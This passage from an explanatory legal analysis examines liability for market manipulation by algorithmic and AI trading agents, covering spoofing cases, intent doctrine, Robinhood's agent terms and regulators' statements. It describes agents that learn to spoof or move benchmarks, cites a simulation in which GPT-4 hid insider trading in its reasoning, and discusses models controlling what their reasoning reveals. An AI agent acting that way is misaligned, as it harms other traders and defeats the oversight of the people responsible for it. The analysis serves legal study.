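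A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, Coscia argued that his large orders were real because other traders could fill them, and did so thousands of times. The court replied in August 2017 that orders that can be filled can still create an illusion of market movement. It also distinguished his orders from lawful conditional ones, such as an order that the exchange cancels unless it can fill the whole amount immediately. A trader who places a conditional order wants the trade if the condition is met, whereas Coscia meant to cancel from the start. The court added that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved this intent, but that a jury could easily infer it from the evidence as a whole.

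### When the code was not enough

In the case against Jitesh Thakkar, prosecutors had suspicious code but weaker evidence about the person who wrote it. Thakkar's company built a trading tool for Navinder Sarao, the British trader whose orders regulators linked to the 2010 flash crash. At each price, the exchange filled the oldest orders first. The tool could keep an order at the back of the queue by changing the order's size whenever someone else joined, so the order stayed visible but was unlikely to fill.

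The function Thakkar wrote for Sarao was well suited to spoofing. Sarao had pleaded guilty to spoofing and testified for the prosecution, but prosecutors still had to prove that Thakkar knew what Sarao planned and meant to help. At the 2019 trial in Chicago, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, and the jury deadlocked on the charges of aiding and abetting. Prosecutors then dropped the case. Thakkar had written a program that someone else used, whereas Coscia had ordered the decoy, explained its purpose to the programmer and used it himself.

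The SEC had better evidence against Athena Capital Research, a New York trading firm that paid $1 million in October 2014 to settle charges of manipulating closing prices. Athena neither admitted nor denied the charges. Before the close, Nasdaq publishes the difference between the buy and sell orders waiting for its closing auction. When buy orders exceeded sell orders, Athena's program would commit to selling in the auction and then buy the shares it needed, many of them in the last two seconds.

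In a simplified example, a firm commits to selling 10,000 shares at the closing price. It buys them in the final seconds at an average of $20.02, which pushes the price up to $20.05, and sells them in the auction for a gain of $300. A program's instructions to buy late have an innocent explanation, because they shorten the time the firm is exposed to price changes. In Athena's case, that explanation was harder to believe because employees had written emails about "owning the game" and the firm called its program Gravy.

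*High Frequency Litigation* (Sokol, 2016) argued that the SEC's cases against high-frequency traders were only peripherally related to their speed. The case against Athena fits that description, since people were moving closing prices with late purchases long before computers did. The SEC could therefore rely on familiar evidence of what employees knew and wanted.

### The programmer's knowledge in Singapore

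*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, addressed a different legal question but explicitly tied a program's state of mind to its programmer. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) summarizes the case. B2C2 was a market maker on a crypto exchange run by Quoine. Its programmer had set a fallback price for the program to quote if the market ever emptied. About nine months later, a fault cut Quoine's platform off from its usual price data, leaving it with only B2C2's fallback quotes. The platform treated these as the market price and calculated that some customers who traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral. It closed their positions by trading with B2C2 at about 250 times the normal rate.

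Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known of the mistake. But no human at B2C2 had known of it when the trades took place. The court reasoned that because the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, it should examine the programmer's state of mind. It asked whether the programmer had known that anyone who accepted the fallback price would be doing so by mistake, and had designed the program to profit from this. Quoine lost because it could not prove that he had.

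Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. This test does not depend on what the programmer foresaw, so it would be easier to apply to a learning agent.

The majority's approach worked because the programmer had personally chosen the fallback price. A programmer who trains a neural network does not choose its prices and may have no idea what they will be. Ashton cites Yeo's argument that the majority's approach depends on determinism and might not suit a program that learns, but a fully trained network can also be deterministic if nobody adds randomness to its choices.

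### What is missing when the strategy was learned

Suppose a learning agent produces the same order pattern as Coscia's programs. Its operator asked only for profit, and the developer's code specifies a neural network, a training procedure and a reward. Prosecutors would have difficulty repeating each step of the case against Coscia.

Investigators examining a trained trading agent would find no line of code that withdraws a large order when someone begins to fill it. The behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers that training adjusted together, and no single number represents the instruction to cancel.

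Park could describe the specification Coscia gave him. An engineer who built the learning agent would truthfully testify that the firm asked for high profits and low costs, which almost every trading firm wants.

Large orders that rarely fill would still look suspicious, but the agent might have another reason for cancelling them. Suppose it posts a small sell order and a large buy order, both genuine offers to trade. When someone takes the small order, the agent treats the purchase as a sign that the price is rising and cancels its large bid because the bid is out of date. Investigators could check whether the agent then bids again at a higher price. It often should if it is still trying to buy, but it would have no reason to if the large order was only a decoy.

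A spoofing program's overall fill rate might also look ordinary. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) imagines a program that trades legitimately 90% of the time and spoofs the other 10%. If 30% of its legitimate large orders fill and none of its spoof orders do, its overall fill rate is 27%, compared with Coscia's 0.08%.

Under US law, spoofing requires an intent to cancel at the moment the trader enters the order. Many learning agents choose one action at a time, so an agent may enter a large bid with no explicit plan to cancel it and only choose to do so a moment later. Ashton argues that these agents plan implicitly, because the value they assign to an action includes the rewards they expect from later steps. The large bid has a high value only because of what usually follows it, including the cancellation. A court would have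 to decide whether this implicit planning counts as intending to cancel.

The lawyer Joe Hall sees a conflict between autonomous trading agents and a legal system that, in the words of a June 2026 notice from Davis Polk, "depends on pinpointing who decided what, and why". Prosecutors can often establish that a firm decided to run a learning agent, but not that anyone decided on the agent's strategy.

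### What the people at the firm knew

Firms make other decisions that do leave evidence, such as choosing the agent's reward. If the reward includes profit on a position tied to a benchmark, the agent has a reason to move that benchmark. This is weak evidence of intent by itself, since a firm has good reasons to measure the profit of a whole account. It becomes stronger if an engineer proposed a penalty for suspicious orders and a manager refused because it would cost too much.

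Test results can show what the firm knew before live trading began, for example that the agent repeatedly cancelled large orders in simulation just after its small ones filled. Warnings from an exchange or a compliance officer can also show what the firm knew. The strongest evidence is that people recognised the pattern in live trading and kept the agent running for its profits.

Intent may therefore change while an agent is running. Suppose an agent starts trading on 1 March and begins to spoof. On 10 April, an engineer emails a manager that the large bids "never trade, but we make money whenever they're up". The manager replies, "Leave it alone", and the agent runs until June. For the period before the email, a prosecutor may be able to show only carelessness. After 10 April, the manager knew what the orders were for and chose to let the agent keep placing them.

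If the manager had instead refused to open the engineer's report, the doctrine of wilful blindness might apply. It treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Bathaee suggests it could cover a trader who sees an agent frequently place and cancel orders, suspects spoofing, and neither monitors nor limits the agent. Cline (2026), an AI company lawyer who submitted a comment to the CFTC, argues that the doctrine does not fit an engineer who chose a reward without anticipating manipulation. Both can be right, because only Bathaee's trader has seen suspicious orders.

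Wilful blindness applies only to people who already suspect something, however, so a firm that never tests its agent may be legally safer than one that tests it and finds a problem. The doctrine also substitutes only for knowledge, and some manipulation offences require a purpose as well.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so an agent built on one may leave a record that a conventional learning agent does not. In Apollo Research's 2023 simulation, for example, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit to having traded on an insider tip. If an agent wrote that a large bid would make other traders raise their prices and that it should cancel the bid once its sale was complete, the record would resemble what Park said about Coscia's decoy.

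Such a record might show the purpose of an order that would otherwise be ambiguous. If someone at the firm read it and let the agent continue, it would also be evidence of what that person knew. It would be much weaker evidence about an operator who never saw it.

A model's written reasoning may not describe what actually led to its decision. Suppose an agent wrote that it would place a large bid to make other traders react. An investigator with access to the same model could test this explanation by rerunning the decision in a simulated market where other traders ignore large bids. If the agent still places the bid after learning that nobody will react, the stated plan was probably not the real cause. Developers sometimes give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so investigators may need the developer's help to obtain the full text.

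Written reasoning is also becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. But it also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace written reasoning.

These findings weaken innocent-looking records as evidence more than incriminating ones. A detailed plan to mislead other traders still needs an explanation, especially if the agent's orders then followed it. A record that mentions only "managing inventory" proves little, since a capable model might have planned the deception without writing it down. If courts treated clean records as proof of innocence, operators would have a reason to instruct their agents to keep their reasoning short and bland.

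### Defining intent for a program

Some scholars would let courts ask what the program itself intended. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law uses intent to assign blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never simply described a person's mental state. Courts already infer intent or attribute it to companies. On this view, a court could find that a program acted intentionally without deciding whether it has a mind.

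Ashton offers definitions that a court could apply. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that was less likely to cause it.

The agent also intends any step necessary to reach an intended result. In the earlier benchmark example, the agent could profit from its $50,000 trading loss only if the benchmark rose, so it intended the rise. Ashton adds oblique intent, which covers side effects the agent considers almost certain, and ulterior intent, which covers future actions. Ulterior intent suits spoofing because the offence depends on what the trader plans to do with an order later. A program that has stopped learning is arguably committed to whatever it would do in each situation, and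 investigators can test a copy to see what that is.

The second half of the fourth condition is too broad for trading. A pension fund that buys a million shares could have bought none, which would have been less likely to raise the price, so under Ashton's definition the fund directly intended the rise. Ashton defends the condition on the grounds that it reflects how courts infer a person's aim from their actions, such as firing a loaded gun at someone's head. But under the CFTC's Rule 180.2, knowing that an order will move the price is not enough to establish intent, so oblique intent is also too broad.

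*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention more narrowly and leaves out side effects. Ashton describes a related approach by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if its best strategy would change when that outcome was impossible. This test separates the two cases. The agent in the example would have no reason to buy at a loss if the benchmark could not move, whereas the pension fund would still buy, at a lower cost, if its purchases had no effect on the price.

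The test closely resembles the one in *Phillips*, where the jury had to ask whether the defendant would have made the same trade without an intent to deceive. Investigators can apply it without interpreting the network's internal numbers. But a trained agent may continue its learned pattern of buying after the benchmark stops responding, so investigators might have to retrain it in a market with a fixed benchmark. They would need to repeat the training several times, because chance alone can lead to different strategies.

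Even a convincing answer would concern only the program. A program cannot commit a crime under current law, so its owner cannot be an accessory to one. Ashton claims, more modestly, that a clear definition of intent would make it harder for owners to say they did not know what their programs intended. That is plausible if the owner could have run the test before trading began.

### Replacing intent with fault

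Other proposals concentrate on the firm's conduct. Bathaee would make liability depend on how closely people supervise a program and how well they can understand it:

| | People can understand the program | The program is a black box |
|---|---|---|
| People supervise its decisions | Ordinary tests of intent | Relying on it without understanding it is relevant to intent |
| It acts largely alone | Liability for carelessness in design, testing or monitoring | The creator or user bears the risk of its opacity |

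A market maker that approves each strategy of a simple program would fall in the top left, and a retail customer who lets a large language model trade unsupervised would fall in the bottom right. The scheme rewards supervision, but nearly all modern learning agents are hard to understand, so most autonomous ones would also fall in the bottom right. How opaque an agent is also depends on how much effort goes into analysing it. Bathaee describes a "strong" black box as one that nobody can analyse even by studying its outputs, but calls this category an idealisation. Investigators who hold a working copy of an agent can at least change its inputs one at a time and see which alter its orders.

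Cline proposes looking for "upstream scienter" in the decisions that came before the trade. Investigators would examine the choice of the agent's reward, its training environment and the decision to deploy it without adequate monitoring or a way to shut it off. Cline argues that the existing ban on any "manipulative or deceptive device" is broad enough to cover a system whose design and training foreseeably lead to manipulation.

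That reading would stretch US law a long way. A result can be foreseeable to a careful engineer even if the actual engineer never thought of it, and failing to foresee it is negligence. In *Hochfelder*, the Supreme Court held that very similar words in securities law do not cover negligence. Cline's approach is easier to defend when developers recognised a serious danger and went ahead, because that can amount to recklessness.

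This line is hard to draw when the risk is small. If tests suggest that an agent will spoof on one trading day in 200, it has about a 71% chance of spoofing at least once in a 250-day trading year, assuming the days are independent. A firm could describe the daily risk as tiny even though a prosecutor could call the annual risk substantial. Ashton notes that a single numerical threshold would not work, because the acceptable risk depends on how much harm would follow.

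Cline would also give firms a safe harbour. If a firm documented its agent's reward function and tested for manipulation, the CFTC would presume that the firm lacked scienter unless the agency could show otherwise. This would reduce the incentive to avoid testing. It might also encourage firms to produce extensive documentation and ignore the test results, although the documentation would then help the CFTC rebut the presumption.

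Negligence is a more natural basis for civil liability than for prison. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, imagine a small firm that tells its agent to obey securities law. The firm doesn't know that the agent's training material includes a version of the US Code from before Congress explicitly banned spoofing in 2010, so the agent spoofs. Peterson and Nolette conclude that people at the firm were at worst negligent, and that constitutional due process generally rules out serious criminal punishment without personal blame. They expect prosecutors and agencies to turn to civil claims. Legislatures could also lower the state of mind required for conviction, as US food and drug law already does for misdemeanours by responsible company officers.

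### Liability for the effect alone

The most direct solution is to impose liability without requiring proof of fault. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Peterson and Nolette cite, argue that the law should hold AI agents and the companies that use them to objective standards, because the agents have no intentions. People who trade at a distorted price lose the same amount whether or not anyone planned the distortion, and the operator keeps the profit.

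Bathaee objects that strict liability works only when people can predict a danger well enough to prevent it or insure against it. He also warns that it would favour large companies, which can better survive an unexpected claim. But a firm that cannot predict its agent's strategy can still limit how much money the agent trades and how long it runs before someone reviews its orders. Bathaee accepts something close to strict liability when an autonomous program operates in a "highly interconnected market", which describes most financial exchanges.

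A harder problem is deciding which effects should count. Honest purchases move prices, and honest market makers cancel most of their orders, so a rule based on either effect would punish ordinary trading. A narrower rule could cover a combination such as Coscia's, in which large orders almost never fill and small ones on the other side often do. A regulator could use such a rule to take back profits without accusing anyone of fraud. It would miss the benchmark agent, whose orders all filled, unless it also accounted for the position that made buying at a loss worthwhile.

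## Who is liable when an agent moves the market

A firm that builds its own trading agent and runs it with its own money is the obvious defendant if the agent distorts a price. Responsibility is less clear for a retail agent, which may combine a model from one company, an account at another and the customer's own instructions. Liability also depends on whether somebody deceived the agent or it learned to manipulate by itself.

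### Is software an agent in law?

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow, classifies computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions unexpectedly. So if a customer's program sells 100 shares, the customer has sold them. US laws on electronic commerce use the term "electronic agent", but mainly to confirm that people can make binding contracts through software without reviewing each one.

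The distinction matters because an employer is generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, and courts attribute an employee's guilty intent to the employer along with the act. If a program is an instrument, its orders count as the operator's, but it has no intent that a court could attribute to anyone.

Reclassifying the program as an agent would change little by itself, since someone would still have to prove that the program had the required state of mind. It would matter much more under the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose, because the operator could be liable even after taking every precaution.

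### When one person answers for another

The Commodity Exchange Act treats an act by any "official, agent, or other person acting for" a firm, within the scope of their work, as the firm's own act. According to The Risk Desk (2016), a federal appeals court explained in *Rosenthal & Co. v. CFTC* (1986) that this rule, which dates from 1921, makes firms strictly liable for such acts. A firm cannot escape liability by showing that it hired carefully and banned manipulation.

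The rule is less useful when a program makes the decision. The words "or other person" suggest that it covers only agents that are people or companies. And although strict liability means the CFTC doesn't have to prove that the firm was at fault, it must still prove that somebody acting for the firm broke the law.

Several other civil routes lead from one person's violation to another's liability:

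| Route | Who can use it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a violator, securities law | SEC and investors | The defendant controlled a person who broke the law. The defendant can escape by proving good faith and that it did not induce the violation |
| Control of a violator, commodities law | CFTC | The same control, and that the defendant lacked good faith or knowingly induced the violation |
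| Aiding and abetting, securities law | SEC | The defendant knowingly or recklessly gave substantial help to a violator |
| Aiding and abetting, commodities law | CFTC and investors | The defendant wilfully helped a violator |
| Failure to supervise, securities brokers | SEC | The broker did not reasonably supervise a person under its supervision who broke the law |
| Failure to supervise, firms registered with the CFTC | CFTC | The firm did not diligently supervise how its staff handled accounts |

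Only the last of these works without a separate violation by another person, so the rest are little use if an agent manipulates a market and no human has broken the law. The Supreme Court ruled in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994) that investors cannot sue for aiding and abetting securities fraud, but the Commodity Exchange Act expressly allows private aiding-and-abetting claims.

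### A false report and 4,000 selling agents

Suppose an attacker sells 50,000 borrowed shares of a small company at $20.00, planning to buy them back for less. The attacker then posts a false report that police have arrested the chief executive. Within minutes, 4,000 retail agents sell 100 shares each at an average of $19.00, and the price falls to $18.00. The attacker buys the shares back at $18.20, for a profit of $90,000.

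Another investor has a standing order to sell 10,000 shares if the price drops to $18.50, and sells them at that price. The company then denies the report, and the shares return to $20.00. The agents' owners have lost $100 each, or $400,000 in total, and the investor with the standing order has lost $15,000.

This would be a severe case at present. 4,000 is under 3% of the agentic accounts Robinhood reported in September, but all these agents would have to own stock in the same small company. A Robinhood vice president quoted by The Information also thought some customers were using their accounts mainly for research.

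The attacker is the easiest party to sue because the report was false, the attacker knew it, and the short sale shows the motive for posting it. The SEC could bring a case under Rule 10b-5, and prosecutors could bring criminal charges.

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must also prove that they relied on the lie and that it caused their loss. None of the agents' owners read the report, and nobody read it on behalf of the investor with the standing order. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts can still presume that investors relied on the market price, and therefore on any public lie reflected in it, if the shares trade in an efficient market, one whose prices quickly absorb public information. But the shares easiest to move with a false report are often thinly traded ones, for which this presumption is hardest to establish.

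Section 9 of the Securities Exchange Act may suit these investors better. It prohibits certain kinds of trading, as well as false statements by people who are trading a security and want to induce others to trade it. Anyone who bought or sold at a price affected by the violation can sue a person who wilfully took part.

Collecting the money is harder. The attacker may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The attacker's $90,000 profit is also much smaller than the $415,000 that others lost, because most of the gain went to people who happened to buy while the price was low. If the SEC recovered the whole profit and distributed it, victims would get about 22 cents for each dollar they lost. A court can order the attacker to pay more than the profit, but victims will probably look for a defendant who is easier to find.

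The investor with the standing order might sue the owners of the agents whose sales drove the price down to $18.50. A manipulation claim would fail, since the owners deceived nobody and their agents sold for an ordinary reason. The investor could instead claim that the owners were negligent in letting a program trade on unverified news.

That claim would probably fail too, because US courts seldom allow strangers to recover purely financial losses for negligence. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income, because they had suffered no personal injury or property damage. Without such a limit, anyone who sold shares because of a false rumour could owe money to everyone else who sold that day.

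The agents' owners have a better chance against the broker, but only if the broker broke a specific promise. A broker owes special duties when it recommends an investment, and it can plausibly argue that carrying out an order from a customer's outside agent is not a recommendation. If the customer had required approval for every trade and the broker's software let the sale through without it, the customer could sue for breach of contract, whether or not selling was a sensible response to the report.

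A negligence or product liability claim against the developer faces the same limit on financial losses, and probably a cap on damages in the developer's terms of service. An owner would have a stronger case if the developer had advertised that its agent verified news before trading. LexBlog also raises the possibility that an autonomous agent gives "investment advice" in the legal sense. It is unclear whether the adviser would then be the developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the agent to customers.

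An adviser owes clients a duty of loyalty and care, but in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that federal law on advisers lets clients sue only to cancel the contract and recover what they paid under it. An owner who paid $20 a month for the agent and lost $100 on the shares might recover the subscription fees, but would need a claim under state law to recover the $100.

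### What Robinhood's terms can settle

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* tells customers that when an agent places orders, "all investment decisions are yours". Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* adds that the company does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit third-party agents. Such terms are likely to settle most disputes between Robinhood and a customer about a bad trade.

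Robinhood went further in its *AI Agent Agreement*, which governed employees' tests of its in-house agent before release and is not its public customer contract. Testers accepted responsibility for any spoofing, wash trading or manipulation of closing prices by the agent, "regardless of whether you intended it". The setting that requires approval for each trade was unfinished and might not work, and switching the agent off would not cancel orders it had already submitted.

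A clause like that can decide who pays, but it cannot establish the intent that an offence requires. If the agent accidentally trades with its own orders, the tester may have to cover the cost, but has not committed fraud by signing the agreement. According to LexBlog, Robinhood's public disclosures suggest that the user is responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the agent. Robinhood may want that, but courts and regulators decide who has broken the law.

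The agreement also binds only the people who accepted it. It does not bind the SEC, or the investor with the standing order, who never agreed to bear the risk of other people's agents. Section 29(a) of the Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or its rules. A broker can require a customer to arbitrate disputes, but it cannot use the agreement to waive its own regulatory duties, such as checking orders before they reach an exchange.

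Robinhood's disclaimer of control is more convincing for an outside agent than for its own. In the test agreement, Robinhood says it did not own or train the language model, which came from Anthropic, and did not write or endorse the agent's responses. But it supplied the tools, the interface and the connection to the market, and it logged every interaction, partly to monitor compliance. If those logs showed the same suspicious pattern in hundreds of accounts, Robinhood would find it hard to argue that the matter concerned only its customers.

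Records can also help a customer. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did. If the agent sold a share that the customer had told it to hold, the records would show this. Under the terms, though, the customer would still bear the loss unless Robinhood had broken a promise of its own.

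### A fund's agent and a benchmark

The agent that lost $50,000 on its purchases to gain $100,000 from a benchmark could do so without an outside attacker. Suppose it belongs to a fund whose manager is registered with the CFTC. An outside developer built the agent, and a broker carries out its trades. On each of 60 days, the fund holds swaps worth $100 million that settle against that day's benchmark. The fund nets $3 million, and investors on the other side of the swaps lose $6 million. On day 21, a trader at the fund recognises the pattern and leaves the agent running for the profits.

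| Defendant | Best claim | What the claimant must prove | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund manager, days 1 to 20 | CFTC: failure to supervise | Staff did not test or monitor the agent diligently | The manager may have run sound tests that found nothing |
| Fund and its manager, days 21 to 60 | CFTC and investors: manipulation | The trader had the required state of mind and acted for them | All the purchases were real, so some courts may demand more than a bad motive |
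| Trader | CFTC and investors: manipulation | The trader knew what the agent was doing and wanted the distorted price | The trader may claim to have thought the agent was reducing risk |
| Broker | CFTC and investors: aiding and abetting | The broker knew of the manipulation and meant to help | It may see the purchases but not the swaps |
| Developer | CFTC and investors: aiding and abetting | The developer knew how the fund would use the agent and meant to help | It may have built an ordinary tool for making profits |

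From day 21, if the trader breaks the law by leaving the agent on, the Commodity Exchange Act's strict rule makes the trader's employer liable too, because running the agent is part of the trader's job. This holds even if managers had banned manipulation and knew nothing about it. Before day 21, no human has a guilty state of mind that a court could attribute to the firm, unless the staff who launched the agent were reckless.

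The change on day 21 also affects compensation. The Act lets people who traded futures or swaps sue for actual damages when someone manipulated the price of the contract or the underlying commodity. It gives the investors on the other side no similar claim for the manager's poor supervision of its staff. They therefore have a good case for the $4 million they lost after day 20, but may be unable to sue for the $2 million they lost earlier.

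Even against the stronger claim, the fund would argue that an investor's gains offset their losses. If an investor lost $30,000 on days when a higher benchmark hurt and gained $10,000 on days when it helped, the fund would put actual damages at $20,000. The CFTC can ask a court for restitution based on victims' losses, which matters here because the fund's $3 million profit would cover only half of the total harm.

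The broker and the developer are much harder to hold liable. A broker that never saw the swaps is in a better position than one that received an alert about heavy buying just before each benchmark calculation, asked the fund about it and got no sensible answer. As in Thakkar's case, supplying a tool that suits manipulation does not prove that the developer intended to help. The evidence of intent would be stronger if the developer had seen the agent move the benchmark in tests and advertised the resulting profits.

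The fund may itself have a claim against the developer for breach of contract or misrepresentation if the developer promised that the agent had passed a manipulation test and hid a failed result. The fund would struggle to recover fines for the period after day 20, because by then its own trader knew what the agent was doing.

### California and Europe

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This applies to developers, operators and brokers that supply their own agents.

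AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new claim. Plaintiffs must still prove that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care and caused a kind of loss that courts compensate. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame. If an agent's owner sued the developer for negligence after the false arrest report, the limit on recovering financial losses would still apply. AB 316 also cannot change the intent requirement in federal manipulation law.

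In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. Claimants would still have had to establish fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

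The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. But it covers only death, injury, harm to property, and the loss or corruption of data, and its introductory text excludes purely financial loss. A customer whose defective agent sells shares at a loss therefore has no claim under the directive.

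Investors in Europe must therefore usually rely on national law, which varies. French law allows people to recover financial losses caused by another's fault. German law is more restrictive, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2011 that an earlier ban on market manipulation did not give investors a right to damages. In the UK, the financial regulator can require a firm that has committed market abuse to compensate those who lost money. Even if a fund's agent manipulates a benchmark under the EU definition from its first day, some of the investors it harms might have no claim.

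### What US officials have said

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026) that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and must tell investors how they use those tools. He acknowledged that opaque models make it harder to understand how decisions are reached and by whom, but saw no need for an entirely new set of rules. He was speaking for himself, not for the Commission.

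This principle clearly covers the fund, which chose the agent and ran it. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), points out that the principle is much less helpful for a retail agent. The broker provides the account, the developer provides the model, and the customer connects them and authorises the agent to trade. Any of the three could say that another deployed the tool.

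On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent Atkins 13 questions about agentic trading and asked for written answers by 31 July. Several concerned liability:

- What obligations and liability do developers have when their agents trade for retail investors?
- Does a customer's choice of a third-party agent change or remove any of the broker's duties?
- When must an agent or its developer register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser?
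- Must an agent, or whoever controls it, act in the customer's best interest and disclose conflicts?

They also asked whether the SEC had consulted brokers and AI companies before agentic trading began, whether it had approved any launch, and what safeguards it required. Other questions covered customers' data, similar agents trading in the same direction, and agents acting on manipulated information or injected instructions. Finally, they asked whether the SEC needed new powers from Congress.

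elmerdata.ai found no public reply as of 13 August, two weeks after the deadline. The signatories belonged to the minority party and could not compel an answer, and agencies sometimes reply to such letters privately. The silence therefore says little about the SEC's legal view, but it leaves brokers free to rely on their own terms in the meantime.

The CFTC has also left much of this question open. In September, the CFTC (2026) announced a public forum on AI and agentic finance, with no new rule on the agenda. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reported that one of the two sessions would consider whether and how existing rules apply to autonomous agents.

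At the forum on 28 October, Selig described a refrigerator that earns rewards from holding the cryptocurrency ether and spends them on groceries. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), he used the example to ask whether the developer must register, who is responsible for what the agent does, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. Existing rules depend on regulators being able to identify each participant and its role. Selig also warned that agents built on similar models might trade alike and that their speed could make surveillance harder.

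Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported that Selig asked the industry for advice. LexBlog notes that the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their algorithmic trading. It is unclear how far those precedents extend to autonomous agents. LexBlog compares this question to the dispute over whether crypto developers are liable for what people do with their software, which years of litigation did not definitively settle.

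### Whose liability would change behaviour

One way to compare proposals is to ask who could prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a false report will cost the 4,000 agents' owners $400,000. Their expected loss is then $40,000 a year. The costs and effects of these precautions are invented:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
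| Every customer checks the agent's news sources | $80,000 | $24,000 | −$56,000 |
| Broker pauses sales when many agents sell one share | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Developer makes the agent look for confirmation | $15,000 | $16,000 | $1,000 |

Robinhood's terms make customers bear the loss. In this example, each customer would have to spend $20 to avoid an expected loss of $6, so none would do so. The broker could prevent half the losses for $10,000, but has little reason to if its customers bear them. Bathaee's scheme, which places the risk of an opaque, unsupervised program on its creator or user, would have the same drawback if courts held the user liable.

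Making the broker liable would give it a reason to act, and it is the only party that sees orders from thousands of customers at once. But a broker cannot see the instructions a customer gives to an outside agent. If it had to cover every loss, it might ban outside agents, and customers would have less reason to supervise their agents. Making the broker liable only when it fails to take reasonable precautions would reduce both problems, though regulators or courts would have to decide which precautions are reasonable.

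The table understates the case for developer liability. If ten brokers of the same size had customers who used the same model, one $15,000 improvement to the model would avoid $160,000 of expected losses. No single broker could improve the model for everyone. But a developer might not know what its customers own or how much they can afford to lose. A developer that earned $20 a month from a customer might forbid trading rather than accept liability for the customer's whole account, and some customers would then use freely downloadable models that no company supervises.

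In the benchmark scheme, it is better to hold the operator, the fund, liable because it can see both the agent's purchases and the swaps that make them worthwhile, and it keeps the profit. If the developer chose the reward, Cline's proposal to examine design and training decisions could make the developer liable too. This would discourage developers from ignoring bad test results, but it would do little if the fund later added the swaps to the reward without telling them.

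Taking back the profit would not be enough to deter the fund. If regulators caught one such scheme in four, the fund would have a 75% chance of keeping its $3 million and a 25% chance of breaking even. To remove the expected gain, it would have to pay $12 million when caught. That penalty would give a fund with large reserves reason to test its agent thoroughly. A retail customer with $1,000 in an agentic account could not pay it, so the threat would add little to the customer's existing reasons for care.

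## Controls that firms and brokers must apply before trading

Fines and lawsuits come after the damage, so regulators also require trading firms and brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and to be able to stop a program that goes wrong. Regulators designed these controls mainly to catch typing errors and broken software, which an automatic check can recognise much more easily than manipulation.

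### One order on its way to the exchange

Suppose an agent wants to bid for 5,000 shares at $9.99, just after a trade at $10.00. The order might go through these checks (the limits are invented):

| Who checks | What they check | Limit | This order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Holding in one company | 20,000 shares | 5,000 if filled |
| Broker | Available money | $200,000 | $49,950 |
| Broker | Order size | 10,000 shares | 5,000 |
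| Broker | Price collar | Within 5% of the last trade | 0.1% below |
| Broker | Repeated orders | 20 identical orders a minute | First of its kind |
| Broker | Trading restrictions | No orders in halted shares | Not halted |
| Exchange | Price band | Within 5% of the recent average | Inside the band |
| Exchange | Self-trading | No trades between one owner's orders | No opposing order |

The order passes the pre-trade controls. If the agent had misplaced a decimal point and bid $99.90, the price collar would have rejected the order. The size limit would have caught a bid for 500,000 shares, and the check for repeated orders would catch a program stuck in a loop.

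### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

In the United States, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires most of the checks that brokers run on share orders. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name, and the broker didn't check them. Any broker with access to an exchange must automatically reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must also block orders that break rules it can check in advance, such as the ban on trading a halted stock.

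The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, though it may hand some duties to another broker. It must review the checks every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

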